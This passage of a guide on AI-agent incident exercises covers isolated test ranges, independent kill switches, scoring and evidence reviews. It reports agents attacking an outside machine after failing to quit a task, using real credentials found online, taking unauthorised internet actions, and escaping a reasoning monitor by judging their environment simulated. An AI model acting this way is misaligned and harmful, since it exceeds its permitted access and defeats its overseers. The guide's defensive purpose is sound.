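Before every run, someone who didn't build the range should check that it can't reach the internet. If a supplier hosts the model, the range should be able to connect to that supplier and nothing else. A setting labelled "offline" proves very little, so the checker has to try each connection that should be blocked and confirm that it fails. Anthropic also asks testers to have the model look for weaknesses, under close supervision and without internet access. A company without specialists shouldn't attempt that, and if it can't verify its range, it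 should use a scripted program instead.

Every key and customer record in the range should be a dummy, so that a leak exposes nothing real. The production test needs a working key, which should have very narrow access and expire when the test ends. The range still needs to be isolated even if all its keys are dummies, because an agent can find real credentials elsewhere. Google's model used real ones that it found online.

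An observer from outside the project should watch the run and be able to halt it without asking anyone. The observer's switch must work separately from the stop procedure under test, for example by cutting the agent's network connection, so that it still works if that procedure fails. The agent also needs a way to give up. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, the model in the January incident had accidentally made its task impossible and tried eight times to leave it. It could not, and later attacked an outside machine.

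An observer should watch the agent's actions and network traffic, and give less weight to its explanations. Anthropic tested software that reads models' written reasoning after a run, and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. Anthropic says that monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably, though the company was testing its own product. A one-hour limit would also help, since the runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours.

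The last rule is to plan for a real incident during the exercise. An attacker may strike that day, or the agent may reach something real. The company needs a phrase that means "this is not part of the exercise", an engineer outside the exercise to watch the ordinary alerts, and a list of people to call. If the agent touches a system outside the scope, the observer ends the exercise, saves the records and has somebody call that system's owner the same day.

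### What banks' live tests offer

European banks already test their defences on production systems. DORA, which sets the bank's reporting deadlines in the invented scenario, generally requires financial companies that supervisors select to undergo a threat-led penetration test at least every three years. Hired testers imitate the attackers most likely to target the company. TIBER-EU, a framework that the European Central Bank published in 2018 and has since aligned with DORA, explains how to run these tests.

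The defenders don't know that the test is happening. A small control team inside the company knows about the test, manages its risks and can suspend it. The attack phase lasts at least twelve weeks. If the testers get stuck, the control team can help them, so that one good defence doesn't leave the rest untested. Afterwards the testers and defenders go through the attack together, step by step.

The billing firm could copy the control team and the joint review on a small scale. It could also run a scripted exercise without telling its engineers when it will happen, since an announced test can't show whether anyone would notice the alert. The firm may have to take part in a bank's test, because DORA allows such tests to include a bank's technology suppliers.

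A company that borrows the banks' method still needs the isolation and the observer. Bank testers are people under contract who can recognise when they have reached the wrong company, but an AI agent may not recognise this, or may carry on anyway. Twelve weeks of testing would be far too much for most companies with one billing agent.

### When a scripted program is enough

Irregular argues that controlled internet access is "at times critical for realistic evaluations", because real attackers use the internet. This argument is somewhat persuasive for a laboratory that needs to know how dangerous a model is before releasing it. But internet access is dangerous even when testers grant it deliberately. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in August that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet after testers gave it access. Semafor reports, citing an unnamed source, that Irregular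 has since cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it has a new way to contain them.

The billing firm only needs to find out whether its people can stop an agent and deal with what it has done. A scripted program is enough to test whether the alert reaches somebody, whether that person can cancel the right key, how long the token lasts and whether the bank answers the phone. The players will notice little difference from a real agent, because they see the same alerts and logs.

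The invented firm needs the real agent only when the answer depends on what the agent does, such as whether it obeys hidden text or tries another route after a refusal. It should therefore start with a scripted program and run the stop test before the restart. It can put off using the range until it has someone who can verify the isolation, and until then it should assume that the billing agent will sometimes obey hidden text.

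## Scoring the exercise and judging whether it helped

Suppose the invented billing firm plays the fictional Friday as a linked exercise in May, spends the summer on repairs and plays it again in September. The directors will want to know whether the firm has improved. The designer can answer most of that question with a clock and a few counts, provided they chose the measures before May and used the same ones both times.

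### Ten things to time or count

All the figures in this table are invented. The September exercise has a different planted email and new injects, but the agent works at the same pace and the alert again arrives at 16:50.

| Measure | Standard | May | September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert to a person who may stop the agent | 15 minutes | 12 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Alert to that person's order | 15 minutes | No order (facilitator stepped in after 30) | 8 minutes |
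| Order to verified stop | 15 minutes | 64 minutes | 62 minutes |
| Actions attempted after the order | 30 at most | 180 | 180 |
| Affected agents found | 3 of 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Affected companies found | 25 of 25 | 4 | 25 |
| Evidence items saved | At least 7 of 8 | 4 | 7 |
| Learning of the bank's false entries to a useful call | 15 minutes | 28 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Legal reports ready by their deadlines | 4 of 4 | 3 | 4 |
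| Wrong statements to the board | 0 | 3 | 1 |

As usual, observers check the stop against an independent log and each evidence item by its file and hash. For the call to the bank, they check that the contact repeats back the account. For the legal reports, the facilitator moves the clock forward to each deadline and asks for a draft approved by someone entitled to file it.

In May the alert reached the right person in 12 minutes, but she wasn't sure she was allowed to stop the agent. By September she had that authority in writing, and she gave the order at 16:58.

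The agent kept working for an hour. In June an engineer had cut the token lifetime from 60 minutes to ten. In August a colleague changed it back without telling anyone, because the shorter tokens had interrupted the evening's licence renewals. The exercise staff had copied the setting from the live system that morning, so the fictional agent stopped at 17:58. The players believed it had stopped by 17:08 and told the directors so.

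### Why a total would hide the failed stop

The firm met one of the ten standards in May and seven in September, but the false refunds made before the agent stopped fell by only 17%, from €260,000 to €216,000. If the tokens had lasted ten minutes, as everyone believed, the September figure would have been €116,000.

Averaging the scores can let good evidence files make up for a failure to stop the agent. Hays and White propose a score of this kind for whole teams, which get up to 10 points each for skills, knowledge, resources, cohesion, adaptability and experience, and the sum is divided by 60. Their example of a well-prepared team scores 0.83. A team that got 1 for resources because it had no tool for stopping an agent, but 10 for everything else, would score higher, at 0.85.

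The firm should instead name a few measures that no other result can offset. For the billing agent, these would be the verified stop, the actions after the order and the wrong statements to the board. The September report would then open with "The agent kept working for an hour after the order" and list the seven successes later, each with its own figure.

### Recording decisions

Each room needs an observer, and the observers' clocks need to agree. For every decision, the observers write down the time, who spoke, what that person said and knew, and whom they told. An invented entry might read: "16:58. On-call engineer: 'I'm stopping the billing agent.' Had read the alert and the payment log. Told the head of security at 17:01." A note that the team "responded quickly" isn't enough to score any of the ten measures.

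Some measures require judgement, so two observers should separately list which statements to the board were wrong, then compare their lists. They should also record every hint from the facilitator, so that the players don't get credit for the facilitator's ideas.

Players can improve their results without improving their response, especially if somebody's bonus depends on the figures. Each of these tricks has a fairly simple remedy:

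- Players can stop every agent as soon as the exercise begins. Observers should also count the work lost, such as licences that nobody renewed by midnight.
- A briefing that contains no facts can't contain a wrong one. Observers should count the important facts that the engineers knew and the briefing left out.
- The clock for calling the bank starts when players learn that the agent has reached it, so a team that never opens the agent's log can't be late. Observers should also time the call from the first false entry, at 16:40. By that measure, September's nine minutes become 29.
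- A manager who knows the date can put the best engineer on call. The designer should take the name from the ordinary rota.

### The after-action report

There is good evidence for holding a discussion straight after an exercise. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief)* (Keiser and Arthur, 2021) combined 61 studies covering 915 teams and 3,499 individuals. Debriefs improved results by 0.79 standard deviations, close to what researchers usually call a large effect. These studies were of training, so they support the twenty-minute discussion on the day more than the written report that directors receive weeks later.

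The written report is still needed because somebody has to make the repairs. Every finding should have a cause, a named owner, a date and a retest. Three invented findings from September show this format.

| Finding | Cause | Owner | Date | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent worked for an hour after the order | An engineer could lengthen token lifetimes without approval | Head of the identity team | 9 October | A stop test on the production agent, run by another team |
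| Management told directors that the agent had stopped | The incident lead relied on a screen showing the key as revoked | Head of security | 2 October | At the next exercise, an observer asks which log supports the statement |
| Nobody could obtain the model supplier's logs | The registered account owner had left the firm | Counsel | 25 September | A deputy requests a harmless log on a Friday evening |

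The cause column is the hardest to fill in. *The role of emergency preparedness exercises* (Skryabina, Betts and colleagues, 2020) uses a distinction from research on how organisations learn. In single-loop learning, an organisation corrects only the process that failed, while in double-loop learning it also questions the policies and assumptions behind the failure. Resetting the tokens to ten minutes would be single-loop learning, and the next engineer with a renewal problem could undo it again. For double-loop learning, the firm also has to ask why short tokens interrupted the renewals and why nobody had to approve the change.

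A finding should stay open until the repair has passed its retest. The billing firm had closed the token problem in June, when the engineer reported that he had fixed it. Hays and White say an exercise should count as successful even if the players fail, because the failure reveals something to improve. That is fair to the players, but the company doesn't benefit until somebody makes the improvement.

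A director who asked these questions about the report would have uncovered most of the September problems:

- Which failures also appeared in the last report?
- Which log shows that the agent stopped, and who read it?
- What were the directors told that the engineers could have known was wrong?
- Which repairs has somebody tested since, and who did the testing?
- Who chose the scenario, and what did they decide to leave out?

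Directors should be suspicious of a report that gives no times or recommends only more training. Other signs of a staged success are players who had seen the injects beforehand, a follow-up action assigned to "IT" rather than a named person, and an outside firm that designed and judged the exercise and hopes to run the next one. A perfect result may be genuine, but it may also mean the exercise was too easy. In *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness*, a study of exercises in Asia, the Middle East and Africa, participants gave their lowest ratings to how well the exercises identified key gaps.

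### Confidence and measured performance

Many organisers judge an exercise by asking the players whether they feel better prepared, but confidence can rise much more than test scores do. *Disaster Preparedness Training for Emergency Medicine Residents Using a Tabletop Exercise* (Sena, Forde and colleagues, 2021) describes a tabletop exercise in which eighteen trainee doctors in New Jersey worked through a mass casualty incident. Their reported confidence rose from 2 to 4 on a five-point scale, and everyone who answered the second survey thought a tabletop was an effective way to teach. Scores on a knowledge test rose only from 63% to 64%. If the organisers had asked only about confidence, they would have reported a clear success. The study had no control group and only 13 replies to the second survey, so it doesn't prove that the doctors learned nothing.

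Research on cyber tabletops offers little more. *Research and Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises* (Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues, 2024) searched a large database of peer-reviewed papers up to July 2023 and found 140 candidates, of which 14 met its criteria. Only three dealt with assessing participants, and only one of those had a structured method. Six evaluated the exercise itself, mainly through surveys and discussion. The review used a single database and concentrated on teaching, so it may have missed relevant work, but the papers it found don't show whether companies that run exercises handle real intrusions better.

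There is more research on exercises for health emergencies. *Design, Facilitation, and Evaluation of Tabletop Exercises for Prehospital Mass Casualty Preparedness* (Prashanth, AlRahma and colleagues, 2026) reviews 13 studies, one of them a randomised trial. Ten recorded participants' reactions, ten tested what they had learned and eight scored their performance during the exercise. Only two looked at what people did in their real work afterwards, and three at results for the organisation. Prashanth and colleagues distinguish performance in an exercise from performance in a real emergency, because the first doesn't guarantee the second. The billing firm's ten measures all cover performance in the exercise.

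*Effective Educational Programs for Disaster Preparedness and Management* (Delbene, Mezini and colleagues, 2026), a review of disaster training for nurses, includes two studies that measured more than opinion. In one, 74 nurses had eight hours of lectures, and half of them also took part in a two-hour tabletop exercise. That half had higher preparedness scores both immediately afterwards and a month later, though the two extra hours of training, rather than the tabletop format, may explain part of the difference.

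In the second study, 39 health workers and students treated simulated casualties in teams, discussed a video of their work and then repeated the scenario. At least half the teams met 23 of the 34 objectives on the first attempt and 31 on the second. Trained observers recorded the results, but the teams already knew the scenario the second time. The billing firm would have had the same problem if it had reused its May injects in September.

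### The Manchester Arena bombing

The best-documented test of exercises against a real event comes from Manchester. In March 2017, health staff there held a one-day tabletop and, a week later, a one-day exercise in which they carried out their response in real time. On 22 May, a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena. Skryabina and colleagues surveyed 86 health staff who had responded to that attack or to two in London the same year, 36 of whom had taken part in a recent exercise and 50 of whom had not. The researchers also interviewed 21 of the Manchester responders.

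Staff who had taken part in an exercise rated their training 3.61 on average, compared with 3.06 for staff who had not. But the two groups rated their own response almost equally, at 4.06 and 3.94, and their organisation's command and coordination at 4.33 and 4.30. Differences that small could easily be due to chance. The paper's abstract claims "strong objective evidence" that exercises improved the response, but all these figures are the responders' own opinions.

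The interviews are better evidence that the exercise helped. One responder said the exercise had taught them to keep operating theatre space free for head injuries, and that they did so on the night. Managers used a new plan for distributing casualties among hospitals because the exercise had given them confidence in it. That plan also helped staff who had not taken part, so comparing them with staff who had could miss a real benefit. Prashanth and colleagues are right that one uncontrolled case can't establish cause, but the accounts are specific enough to take seriously.

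Only 5 of the 13 tabletop participants said the exercise had made a difference to their response, compared with 24 of the 28 in the real-time exercise. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because some people attended both and the tabletop was mainly for commanders. The real-time exercise used the Emergo Train System, a fairly simple, low-fidelity simulation. *Benefits of low-fidelity simulations like Emergo Train System (ETS)* (Ratwatte, Skryabina and colleagues, 2025) found that such simulations can bring many of the same learning benefits as full-scale exercises. Carrying out the steps against a clock may therefore matter more than realistic surroundings, which is encouraging for a company that can afford only a scripted program and a test key.

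There is still little evidence on whether exercises help. *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* (Chambers, Khan and colleagues, 2025) calls their effect on real emergencies "an underdeveloped area of research". Most of the 15 studies it reviewed described a single exercise.

### Readiness surveys and the companies that answer them

The claim that only one company in five has tested a response plan for AI failures comes from Grant Thornton's *The AI proof gap* (2026), a survey of 950 senior business leaders. The Global Legal Post's *Majority of US business leaders not confident they could pass AI audit* reports that another 48% had a written but untested plan, 29% were still developing one and 3% had none. These categories don't specify what the test involved, so an hour's discussion and a live stop test could both count.

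Grant Thornton (2026) also reports that only 7% of manufacturers have a tested plan, the lowest rate of any sector. The survey covered ten industries (Grant Thornton, *Without C-suite alignment, AI performance sputters*, 2026). If each industry had about the same number of respondents, that 7% is about seven people.

Grant Thornton sells advice on governing AI, and its page on manufacturers invites readers to request a meeting. The one-in-five figure may still be roughly right, but executives were describing their own companies, and nobody checked the plans. Another survey of more than 800 respondents, by Economist Enterprise (2026) with support from the data security company Rubrik, reports that 98% of organisations have already had a disruptive incident involving an agent. The survey probably defined "disruptive" very broadly, and a board shouldn't use its figure to estimate how likely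 a serious compromise is.

Even an accurate survey could not show that exercises work, because companies that run them differ from those that don't. They probably have more security staff, and their regulators or insurers may demand more of them. In an invented example, round-the-clock staffing cuts the time to stop an agent from three hours to one, and exercises have no effect. If 80 of 100 companies that run exercises are staffed round the clock, their average is 1.4 hours. If only 20 of 100 other companies are, their average is 2.6 hours. A survey would show that companies that run exercises stop agents almost twice as fast. The bias can also make exercises look less effective than they are, if companies start running them because they have had a bad year.

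None of these studies or surveys compares how companies that ran exercises and companies that didn't handled a compromised agent. The health research is probably a reasonable guide to whether exercises help people know their roles and call one another, but not to whether they help with problems that have no equivalent in hospitals, such as an access token that keeps working after somebody cancels the key.

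A large company could run a small trial. With eight on-call teams, it could choose four by lot to do the exercise, then give all eight an unannounced stop test three months later, using a scripted program. If the exercise made no difference, there would be only a 1 in 70 chance that the four teams that took part would all be faster than the other four. The teams that took part would have to keep what they learned to themselves until the test, which may be difficult. In Manchester, staff who had taken part in an exercise helped colleagues who had not.
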